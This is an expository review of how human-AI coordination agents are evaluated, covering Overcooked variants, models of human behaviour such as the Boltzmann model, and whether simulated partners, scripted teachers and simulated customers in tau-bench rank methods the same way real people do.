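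The gap between self-play agents' scores with copies of themselves and in cross-play also depends on how the agents were trained. Kang and colleagues found gaps of 246 on Coordination Ring and 190 on Forced Coordination, while Gessler and colleagues found 118 and 61. On Cramped Room, Kang and colleagues measured 66 and Gessler and colleagues measured 2. Both groups used the same basic algorithm with ten runs, so the difference presumably comes from settings or code. A small gap can simply mean that both scores are low. Another method in Kang and colleagues' comparison scored 38 with copies and 43 in cross-play on Forced Coordination, a gap of only 5.

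Cross-play scores on Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout range from 41 to 316 across seven methods, so the game can still distinguish stronger methods from weaker ones. The Asymmetric Advantages layout is less useful for this, since most methods score well on it.

Most importantly for agents meant to work with people, cross-play differs from play with people because a partner from another training run is still an expert that never hesitates. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When a human player left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This happened even though Cramped Room is the easiest layout, where Gessler and colleagues' own agents had almost no gap in cross-play. This too is a failure of state coverage, and it is what a person would complain about.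 In their appendix, Gessler and colleagues accept that the original game was a challenging test for partners of varying skill and strategy. Their objection is strong for studying how independent agents settle on compatible conventions, but much weaker for testing whether an agent can cook with a person.

### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues' replacement, *OvercookedV2*, makes coordination necessary by hiding information. Cooks see only the squares near them and start in random places. There are several ingredients, and a sign shows which soup to make, but only a cook standing near it can read it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one can cost 20. The new layouts come in three families, each with a simple and a more complex version:

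- In Grounded Coordination, only one cook can read the sign. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button. The cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, and they have to work out a code between them during the game.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. One cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredient that the other puts in the pot.

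The researchers compared self-play, self-play with added states, fictitious co-play and *other-play*. Other-play randomly swaps the ingredients' identities for each agent during training, so that the agents can't come to rely on an arbitrary code such as "an onion on the middle counter means broccoli soup". These are the average cross-play scores from ten training runs:

| Layout | Self-play | Added states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
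|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored at least 145 with copies of themselves on every layout, so none of the methods comes close to solving the problem. Adding states helped a lot on the simple Demo Cook layout but little on several others, which supports the claim that the new game requires more than state coverage.

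The ranking depends on the layout. Fictitious co-play came first on four layouts and last on both versions of Demo Cook. Most of its leads were small compared with the variation between pairs, but its 111-point deficit on the simple Demo Cook layout was not. When the agents played with copies of themselves, fictitious co-play came last on all six layouts, so a researcher who judged methods that way would have rejected it. It might have done better with more practice partners, since the population contained only eight agents at three stages of training.

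On the ring version of Grounded Coordination, every method scored within 16 points of zero, which is what two cooks who do nothing would score. This is a floor effect, so the ranking of the methods there means little. Gessler and colleagues also left experiments with people to future work, so in that respect the test is further from human play than the 2019 study.

### The old kitchens in 2026

Researchers still use the original layouts. Kang and colleagues tested agents on all five, with a human proxy and with 40 people who each played 60-second games without knowing which method controlled their partner. Their method came first on every layout with both the proxy and the people. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) answers the complaint about hidden information by arguing that an open view of the kitchen is an advantage, because any difficulty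 must then come from the partner's behaviour. That is a fair defence if the agent's job will also be in plain view, as when two people carry a sofa, but an assistant and its user often each know things the other doesn't.

The five layouts are not equally informative. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired the members of a varied population with one another and found distinct groups of playing styles on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but more uniform behaviour on the other three layouts. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) keeps only Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, adds a layout called Pipeline, and tests teams of three as well as two. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) combines old and new layouts with partners that have hidden preferences, an approach it takes from the 2023 method Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

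A game with two cooks tests teamwork with a stranger only if a cook has to guess what an independent partner will do. In *DUOCOOK* by Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026), a single model that reads images and text controls both cooks in 20 three-dimensional kitchens, so the results measure planning and image understanding instead. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders.

Zhang and colleagues changed the kitchens as well as the partners. Most earlier methods train and test on the same layout, so the researchers trained those methods separately on each of the original five. Their own agent trained on generated kitchens and saw none of the five before the test. It still had the best average cross-play score on them, and it scored highest with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. On 100 more kitchens that no agent had seen, the methods trained on a single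 layout failed.

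## What do people do in richer tasks that simple tasks never bring out?

Cooks in the original Overcooked kitchens can only make onion soup. Two players may disagree about who carries the onions or which way to walk round a counter, but not about which dish to make. Some researchers have therefore built tasks with more recipes, more goals or free use of language. People in these tasks behave in ways that simple models of people don't predict. It is harder to show that the extra richness is the reason, because people have stubborn habits in the small kitchens too.

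### The Boltzmann model

A program that learns from people, or works beside them, often needs a rule for predicting what a person will do. A common choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people usually pick good actions but sometimes make mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each action is that action's exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the modelled person comes closer to always picking the best one. The Bradley–Terry formula for choosing between two clips is the same rule with β = 1.

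Suppose β is 1 and a person has two possible actions, worth 10 and 0. The Boltzmann model predicts that the person will choose the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, while a perfect reasoner never would. A researcher who watched 1,000 choices by a person who fits the Boltzmann model would have a 96% chance of seeing no mistakes, which would leave no way to tell the two models apart. A third model, of somebody who acts purely from habit, would also fit if the habit was the better action. A task with only one sensible action at each step therefore cannot test a model of human behaviour, because very different models all fit the data.

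The Boltzmann model can predict people poorly when they choose repeatedly between equally good options. Suppose there are two equally good routes to work. The model treats each morning as an independent coin flip, so it gives a 1 in 1,024 chance that a person will take the left route ten times in a row. Yet many commuters settle on one route and keep to it. Changing β doesn't help, because the model gives two equally good routes a 50% chance each whatever β is.

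### Habits in small kitchens

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) trace this failure to the model's assumption that past actions don't help predict future ones once the current situation is known. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the value the person places on a short walk is fixed in the model, the model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

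Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies instead of single actions or runs:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy)

Each person now has one policy and sticks to it, so every action is evidence about the next. The full model also needs a starting distribution, which weights the policies before rewards are taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. For the two equally good routes, it gives ten left turns in a row a probability of about 31%. After those ten, the probability of an eleventh left turn is 98%.

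Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. On all three layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. A model can do this badly because the measure they used, −ln(probability given to the action that the person took), heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that gave the person's action a 1% probability gets a penalty of 4.6, while one that spreads its guesses evenly over the game's six actions gets only 1.8. The new model did almost as well as behavioural cloning, although it had no human recordings to learn from beforehand and adapted to each person during a game lasting less than three minutes. On each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan also show a person repeating an inefficient move every time the same position comes up.

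People deviate systematically from the best play even in the old kitchens with one recipe, so this doesn't require a rich task. A kitchen with a few squares of floor is enough if positions recur and the person has several acceptable moves. People who steer a robot arm also deviate systematically, in that their pauses depend on what they did a moment earlier.

Better predictions may not make a better teammate, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained cooking agents with each model as a practice partner, then paired them with a human proxy. Agents trained with the new model consistently scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. But agents with a memory, which could in principle have learned their partner's habits during the game, did about as well as agents without one. They suspect this is because agents with memory are harder to train.

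### Personality, context and change

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) make a broader case against the Boltzmann model in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, arguing that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may judge an agent differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than a phone owner checks the phone's assistant. People also tire, lose interest or learn how the system works, so the same person may answer differently an hour later.

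The formula can account for some of this if a researcher fits a separate β to each person or lets β fall as the person tires. Those changes would capture differences in how often people err, but not a consistent error, such as always judging a clip by its last half-second. *B-Pref* does simulate a teacher who gives more weight to recent events, along with others who make mistakes or skip comparisons. Lindner and El-Assady call this a promising step but object that *B-Pref* uses neither human data nor the research on cognitive biases.

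Their position paper has no experiment, so it doesn't show how often a better model of people would change which algorithm performs best. They also concede that the main reason for using simple models is that they make learning more tractable. If feedback is biased in ways that vary from person to person, it is less clear how an agent could learn the right reward at all.

### Where a task leaves room for surprise

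Several features of a task allow people to do things that a simple model would miss:

- There is more than one sensible goal. Somebody furnishing a spare room may want a study or a nursery.
- There are several good ways to reach the same goal, such as laying the table before or after cooking.
- Situations recur, which gives habits time to show.
- The person knows something that the agent doesn't, such as a guest's allergy.
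- The person gives instructions in ordinary language, which can be vague.
- The person has time to play around without trying to score.

As with ranking reversals, finding the cause of a behaviour requires changing one feature at a time. Otherwise the behaviour might be due to a new floor plan, a different group of participants or another version of the software.

### A partner who wants tomato soup

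*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added a second ingredient to Overcooked. In the layout Distant Tomato, three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. Another new layout, Many Orders, has three recipes and three pots, one of which stands between the two cooks.

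The main comparison is between two ways of preparing an agent for partners it hasn't trained with. One is fictitious co-play, where the agent practises with self-play agents and their earlier versions. Yu and colleagues used 36 practice partners, made up of three versions of each of 12 self-play agents. These partners all learned from the game's own score, so in Distant Tomato they all came to cook onions. An agent trained with them has never practised with a partner that makes tomato soup. When its human partner puts tomatoes in a pot, it may add an onion and ruin the soup.

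*Hidden-utility self-play*, the paper's own method, gives some practice partners tastes of their own. Each of these partners earns a hidden reward that adds up events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁ × (tomatoes put in a pot) + w₂ × (onions put in a pot) + …

The program draws the weights at random from short lists. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −10, for instance, the partner earns 30 for filling a pot with tomatoes and loses 30 for filling it with onions. Each partner trains beside a teammate that pursues the ordinary score. The program trains 36 such partners and keeps the 18 that behave most differently from one another. The final agent practises with these and with 18 others that pursue the ordinary score.

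Yu and colleagues tested both methods with human proxies, scripts and 60 people, 12 on each layout. The proxies were built from Carroll and colleagues' onion-only recordings, so they couldn't play the new layouts. The table shows average scores over both positions in the kitchen. FCP is fictitious co-play, HSP is hidden-utility self-play, and the tomato script is a program that only puts tomatoes in pots.

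| Layout | Proxy: FCP | Proxy: HSP | Tomato script: FCP | Tomato script: HSP | People: FCP | People: HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 259 | – | – | 330 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 161 | 160 | – | – | 183 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 94 | 107 | – | – | 123 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | – | – | 16 | 278 | 336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | – | – | 283 | 318 | 317 | 383 |

On the old layouts with proxies, the two methods had equal or fairly close scores. With the tomato script in Distant Tomato, hidden-utility self-play scored almost 18 times as much as the other method. But the script is an extreme partner, and the same researchers chose both the script and the list of events that shape the practice partners' tastes. They checked that the script was not among the practice partners and behaved differently from them, but they had still prepared their agent for a partner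 that favors tomatoes.

The advantage in Distant Tomato disappeared with real people, and fictitious co-play averaged 17 points more. This is weak evidence of a ranking reversal because each agent played only 36 games in each position, three with each person. Even if these games were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points.

The people in this part of the study had instructions to score as high as they could, and cooking onions was the best way to do that. With players who preferred onions, the two methods averaged 344 and 340, so most of the 17-point gap came from the other games. Perhaps the agent trained by hidden-utility self-play helped make tomato soups, which earn fewer points. It was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot that already had tomatoes in it, on average 1.41 times per game. It also put the wrong ingredient into such a pot less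 often than the agent trained by fictitious co-play, 0.21 times against 0.37. The agents clearly differed in how they treated a partner who had started a tomato soup, but the more accommodating agent didn't get a higher score for it.

The richer kitchens let people cook tomatoes, which was impossible in the old ones. But the new layouts also have different floor plans, and different people played them, so either could account for some of the other differences in behaviour. Removing the tomatoes from Distant Tomato and testing the same agents again would isolate the effect of having a choice of ingredients.

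The scores suggest that the new method can help even when there is no choice of dish. It led by 34 points with people on Counter Circuit, an old layout with only onions, because it was better at passing onions over the counter. Yu and colleagues' versions of the other methods scored well above the best published results with the same proxies, so they weren't badly tuned. The new method's largest lead, 66 points on Many Orders, also had little to do with people's preferences. Its agent took 5.64 soups per game from the middle pot, while the one trained by fictitious co-play took 1.93 and mostly used the pot in front of it.

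### Do people follow more conventions in a harder kitchen?

People can also differ in how they share the work, even when they agree on the dish. A *convention* is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem that keeps coming up, such as both cooks walking clockwise. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe CoMeDi, a method that searches for conventions that don't work with one another. It trains them one at a time, and each new convention tries to maximise:

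score with a copy of itself − a × score with the most compatible earlier convention + b × score in mixed games

The constants a and b set the weight of each part. The subtraction rewards a convention for clashing with the earlier ones, but an agent can cheat by learning a secret handshake, such as leaving a plate in an odd place, and sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't respond. Mixed games prevent this because they begin with moves from both the new and the earlier convention, then switch without warning to play between the agent and its copy. An agent that sabotages a game because it looks strange loses points it could have earned with that copy. In a small test game where two players move along a beam, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of mismatched games without this protection and in none with it.

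Sarkar and colleagues trained a CoMeDi agent on eight such conventions and had 25 people play with it and with three other agents. On Coordination Ring, people delivered an average of 3.68 soups per game with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed games, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. A human expert playing with eight other people averaged 3.25. On the simpler Cramped Room, the CoMeDi agent again had the highest average, at 4.72, compared with 4.28 for the version without mixed games and 3.68 for self-play.

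The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the eight conventions people followed in situations from their games with the CoMeDi agent. For each convention, the table shows how many players followed it more often than any other. The last column is the chance that two randomly chosen players share a convention.

| Layout | First convention | Second | Third | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
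| Cramped Room | 16 players | 8 | 1 | 49% |
| Coordination Ring | 20 players | 3 | 2 | 65% |

Players were less divided on Coordination Ring than in Cramped Room, where Sarkar and colleagues expected conventions to matter less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a kitchen that demands more coordination brought out more variety. The comparison is rough, however. Everybody played Cramped Room first, so they had practised and may have settled into a style before they reached Coordination Ring. The two layouts also have different sets of eight conventions, and on both layouts the classifier couldn't confidently match more than half of the situations to any convention. The agent also influences the result, because people adapt to a partner that keeps walking clockwise.

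The study does show that people in a small kitchen don't all play alike. On Coordination Ring, one player matched the eighth convention in 65% of the classifiable situations and the first in only 27%, although the first was by far the most common overall. Nobody always followed a single convention. The CoMeDi agent has no memory, so it sometimes broke a pattern it had established with a person, and one participant complained that the agent interrupted the flow.

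### Open requests and hidden goals

In a kitchen game, people can surprise an agent only through the moves the game allows. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group gave people a much wider range of expression in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The group built a virtual playroom with randomly arranged toys, furniture and shelves, and recorded 610,608 sessions of up to two minutes between two people. One person, the setter, looked around and typed a request or a question, and the other, the solver, had to respond.

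In one session, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. The researchers count this as a success, although the setter presumably meant the aeroplane. A coded reward for lifting the aeroplane would have recorded a failure, while one for lifting any object near the table would have recorded a success without detecting the misunderstanding.

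The setters typed 320,144 different messages, which the researchers count as unique tasks. This overstates the variety of goals, since "lift the red plane" and "please lift the red plane" are different messages with the same goal. Only a small fraction of the sessions were free-form. In the rest, the setter received one of 24 basic prompts, such as an instruction to ask the other player to bring something. Up to ten additions encouraged further variation, for instance by telling the setter to refer to objects by colour.

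The researchers used prompts to get enough examples of particular words and skills, but the prompts make it hard to tell where the variety came from. It could reflect the richness of the room, the freedom to type, the random arrangement of the toys or the instruction to mention colours. A comparison with a nearly empty room, using the same prompts, would show how much the objects contributed. The ambiguity of the aeroplane request, though, seems to come from free language and a room with several objects in it, because the solver could not have misunderstood a button marked "lift the aeroplane".

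A task can also leave room for surprise in its goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces a Minecraft game where an assistant helps to build a structure that only its partner can see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, whereas most earlier work on assistance games had considered only a few possible goals. If all goals are equally likely, an assistant can identify the right one out of four with two well-chosen yes-or-no questions, but would need about 1,330 questions for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. It therefore has to start helping long before it knows the whole plan, for example by continuing a wall that its partner has begun.

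The study compared assistants on structures they hadn't seen in training, with a human proxy as the builder. The assistant trained with the new algorithm contributed about 27% of the structure, and the proxy needed about 158 actions. This assistant was more effective than one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison tests whether an assistant can cope with a huge number of goals, but it provides little evidence about what people do when they have so many to choose from, because a proxy did the building. A proxy trained on recordings may never behave like a person who changes the plan halfway through or decides that the assistant's mistake looks better than the original design.

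### Is the variety just noise?

People differ in many ways that don't matter to an agent working with them. Two cooks can take different paths to the same pot without getting in each other's way, and an agent that works well with one will work well with the other. Sarkar and colleagues make this point against methods that measure variety by counting different actions. Their own measure is more useful because it is based on whether the score falls when partners with different styles work together. If the score doesn't fall, a test that includes both styles is no more informative than a test with one.

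Variety can also be random. Suppose 20 people each choose between two equally good routes ten times, and they go left 100 times out of 200. They may all be choosing at random with even odds, in which case about 89% of them should go left between three and seven times. Or ten people may always go left and ten always go right. The overall average is the same in both cases, but an agent can learn to predict each person's choices only in the second. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs several records of the same person in the same situation, like those that Laidlaw and Dragan found in Carroll and colleagues' recordings of Overcooked games.

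Even when the variety is real, it makes agents harder to compare. In Yu and colleagues' study with people, scores typically varied by about 27 points on Coordination Ring and 70 on Distant Tomato. If these are standard deviations between independent games, detecting a difference of one soup (20 points) would take about 29 games per agent on the first layout and about 192 on the second, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A study of fixed size may therefore be more likely to miss a real difference between agents on Distant Tomato, the richer layout.

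The hardest case is telling a preference from a mistake. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a sensible choice under some hidden reward. A record of somebody cooking tomatoes therefore fits equally well with a player who dislikes onions or a beginner who hasn't noticed how far away the tomatoes are. A helpful agent would cook tomatoes with the player who dislikes onions and perhaps nudge the beginner towards onions. Over 90% of the study's participants had never played Overcooked, so some of the tomato soups may have been beginners' errors. The researchers could have learned more by telling players that onion soup scores higher and then watching who still chose tomatoes in games where the score didn't matter.

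## Can a simulated person pick the same winner as real people?

Researchers often replace the people in a test with human proxies, scripted teachers or language models that play customers.

Using simulated people mainly saves time. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran an agent through 375 customer-service tasks with language models as customers, and one of the cheaper models cost less than two cents per task. Seshadri and colleagues, who worked with human participants, expected each person to need 35 to 40 minutes for four such tasks. At that pace, testing one agent on all 375 tasks would take nearly 60 hours of participants' time.

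Repeating a study with real people can be harder than paying for it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons of Atari clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computer time for training cost about $25. But a researcher who changes one setting has to recruit people again, and anyone who took part before has already learned from the earlier version. Researchers can run a simulated person with every version of an agent, with no memory of the others.

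A simulated person can be useful for comparing methods even if it doesn't reproduce human scores, because shifting every method's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. A researcher who only wants to choose one method doesn't even need the full order to be right, as long as the method that does best with the simulated person also does best with real people.

### Five methods in Overcooked

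Researchers often measure how well two rankings agree with *Spearman's rank correlation*. For each method, take the difference d between its two ranks. With n methods and no ties, the correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. For five methods, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the formula becomes r = 1 − (sum of d²) / 20.

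*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to check simulated partners in Overcooked. The study analysed games by 145 people aged 18 to 35, recruited at a university. Each person played for about a minute with each of seven agents on two layouts. The order was random, and players could tell the agents apart only by hat colour.

The comparison of rankings covers five of the seven methods. Self-play, fictitious co-play (FCP) and hidden-utility self-play (HSP) are among them. MEP is a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards the practice partners for varied behaviour, and COLE adds new practice partners generation by generation. These are the ranks on Coordination Ring when the test partners were people and when they were agents trained by self-play:

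| Method | Rank with people | Rank with self-play partners | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FCP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| HSP | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| COLE | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so r = 1 − 6/20 = 0.70.

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods with a human proxy and with a set of partners that they had designed themselves. The full comparison is:

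| Layout and test partner | MEP | FCP | HSP | COLE | Self-play | r with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring: new partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring: human proxy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring: self-play partners | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
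| Counter Circuit: new partners | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit: human proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit: self-play partners | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

On Coordination Ring, MEP came first with every kind of partner, including people, so any of the simulations would have identified the right method. On Counter Circuit, people scored highest with HSP. MEP came first with the human proxy but third with people, and COLE came first with self-play partners but fourth with people. Only the new partners gave the same winner as people on both layouts.

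A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right winner. Swapping the top two of five methods gives r = 0.90, the same as swapping the second and third, because any swap of neighbouring ranks lowers the correlation equally. Anyone choosing a single method should check the top of the ranking as well as the correlation.

The self-play method also makes the simulations look better than they are. It came last in every row, and researchers had known since 2019 that agents trained this way often play badly with people. If we leave it out and compare the other four methods, r falls from 0.60 to 0.20 for the proxy on Counter Circuit and from 0.10 to −0.80 for the self-play partners there. On Coordination Ring, it falls from 0.90 to 0.80 for the proxy and the new partners, and from 0.70 to 0.40 for the self-play partners.

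With only four methods, luck can produce good agreement. Four of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human order, so a simulation that ordered the methods at random would do that well one time in six. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so two methods whose scores differ by a fraction of a soup may change places by chance.

### How the best partners were made

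Wang and colleagues built the partners that agreed best with people, using much the same method HSP uses to build its practice partners. They trained each candidate on the ordinary score plus rewards or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as 10 points for taking an onion or −20 for delivering a soup. For each candidate, they also trained a specially adapted teammate, called its *best response*.

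The researchers generated up to 194 candidate partners and chose a group whose best responses behaved as differently as possible. They compared best responses because two partners may move around the kitchen differently but need the same help, and so test the same skill. They then added earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

The scoring also adjusts for each partner's ability. It divides the agent's score with a partner by the score of the best response, a teammate trained specially for that partner. An agent that scores 90 with a partner whose best response scores 120 gets 0.75. A clumsy partner therefore doesn't count heavily against the agent, because the best response also scores poorly with that partner.

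The new partners are similar to HSP's practice partners, which could give HSP an advantage in the test. On Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher with the new partners than with people. But it ranked just as high with the human proxy, which learned from recordings of people, so the similarity may not be the reason. The new partners tied with the proxy on this layout, and their advantage over it comes entirely from Counter Circuit.

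Yu and colleagues also found that people on Counter Circuit scored higher with hidden-utility self-play than with fictitious co-play, which gives the human result some independent support. The order was the same with their human proxies, but it was reversed with the proxy in Wang and colleagues' study. Two groups using proxies on the same layout can therefore reach different conclusions about the same two methods, perhaps because they trained their agents or proxies differently.

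Wang and colleagues argue that self-play agents make poor test partners because they resemble the practice partners used in methods such as FCP and MEP. The resemblance may be a real problem, but it doesn't explain these rankings. It would give FCP and MEP an unfair advantage, yet neither ranked higher with self-play partners than with people on either layout. COLE did, rising from fourth to second on Coordination Ring and from fourth to first on Counter Circuit.

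### People and scripts as teachers

Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons, using either human answers or those of their synthetic oracle, a simulated teacher. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. In most Atari games, agents trained with human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained with the same number of oracle answers. They often did about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer oracle answers.

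On a few tasks, the two kinds of teacher led to very different results. In one, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned to walk significantly better from people than from the simulated teacher. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this instruction seems to have caused the improvement. The coded reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. A script that followed the same instruction might have taught the robot just as well as people did.

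In the racing game Enduro, people's judgement seems to have helped the agent learn. The agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does by trying random actions, so at first the score gives it little to learn from. People tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their preferences outperformed one trained directly on the score, while an agent trained on the oracle's answers had difficulty learning the game.

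People were worse teachers than the oracle in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. With people's answers, the agent never learned to clear the first level, but with the oracle's answers it eventually did almost as well as with direct training. Christiano and colleagues suspect that one- or two-second clips of this game are confusing to watch. The oracle doesn't have that problem because it looks up the reward.

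These differences can change which kind of training looks better. In Enduro, learning from human comparisons beat direct training on the score, and in Qbert it did much worse. Neither result would have appeared with the oracle. But the study doesn't establish that people and the oracle would rank two preference-learning methods differently. Direct training serves only as a benchmark, since it can't be used when nobody has a coded reward, and each human result comes from a single training run.

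Christiano and colleagues compared several versions of their method, but only with synthetic answers. One experiment replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither kind of feedback was consistently better on Atari. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A simulated teacher with exact scores doesn't have this difficulty, so the experiment may understate how much comparisons help when the teacher is a person.

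### Scripted teachers with flaws

Lee and colleagues made their scripted teachers less perfect in *B-Pref*. The teachers choose between two clips according to the Boltzmann model, and the value R of each clip is a weighted sum of its rewards:

R = sum of γ^(H − t) × (reward at step t)

Here H is the number of steps in the clip. A value of γ below 1 makes the teacher give less weight to earlier steps. The benchmark has six teachers, five of which change the perfect teacher in one way:

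| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random according to the Boltzmann model, with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips have a low reward |
| Equal | Calls two clips equally good when their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so a step ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as the last |

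Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms. PrefPPO is a newer version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first explores without feedback so that its early clips show more varied behaviour. It also recalculates the rewards for old experience whenever its reward model changes, so it can keep reusing that experience.

PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, with large gains on the robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. But on a four-legged walking task, teachers that skipped some pairs or called them equal were more useful than the oracle, a perfect teacher that always picks a winner even if the difference is tiny.

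Lee and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE is usually the better of the two algorithms, and they do not report that the ranking depends on the teacher. Even if the ranking held for all six teachers, that would be limited evidence about people, because every teacher starts from the same hidden reward that determines the final score, and each has only one flaw. None of them would prefer a clip because a car is getting closer to the one ahead, unless the hidden reward already gave points for that.

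The best way to choose clips for comparison might also differ with real people. PEBBLE learned best on the four-legged task when it selected pairs for which its reward model was uncertain. The simulated teacher that could call clips equal did so more often for these pairs than for others, yet the agent still learned more from them. People may find such close pairs hard to judge and answer less reliably. Testing the same selection rules with human teachers would show whether uncertain pairs still work best.

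*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* compared several methods with both human and scripted teachers. One rival method scored much lower with scripted teachers, but the paper's own method still had the best average. For preference learning, there is good evidence that the type of teacher can change scores, but little evidence that it reverses the ranking of methods.

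### Simulated customers in τ-bench

Agents based on language models need a simulated person who can hold a conversation. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It receives a private instruction describing who the customer is and what they want, such as a change to an order, so the agent has to ask for the information it needs. The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

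The agent has to leave the database in the expected state and give the customer all the information the task requires. A program checks for that information by searching the agent's messages for specific text. The customer never grades the agent, but what it tells the agent, and when, still influences the result.

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. They ran each version three times:

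| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap of almost 9 points between the two Sonnet models is about three times its standard error. It is the widest of the six gaps in the table, so luck may have enlarged it somewhat. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks. Seshadri and colleagues note that these explanations are hard to separate.

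The test with people used 18 of the retail tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%) from five earlier runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

The average understates the errors because they go in both directions and partly cancel. Seshadri and colleagues therefore measured the *calibration error*, the average absolute gap between the human and simulated success rates across the six levels. It was 15.1 points for the US participants. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time.

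Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The agent was probably unlucky on some tasks at the 0% level, and a new set of simulated runs would produce a few successes too. The same effect can't easily explain the gap at the 60% level, because the agent's average over all tasks was about 68%, so new runs would tend to raise the result slightly. The finding that simulated customers make moderately difficult tasks look too easy is therefore better supported.

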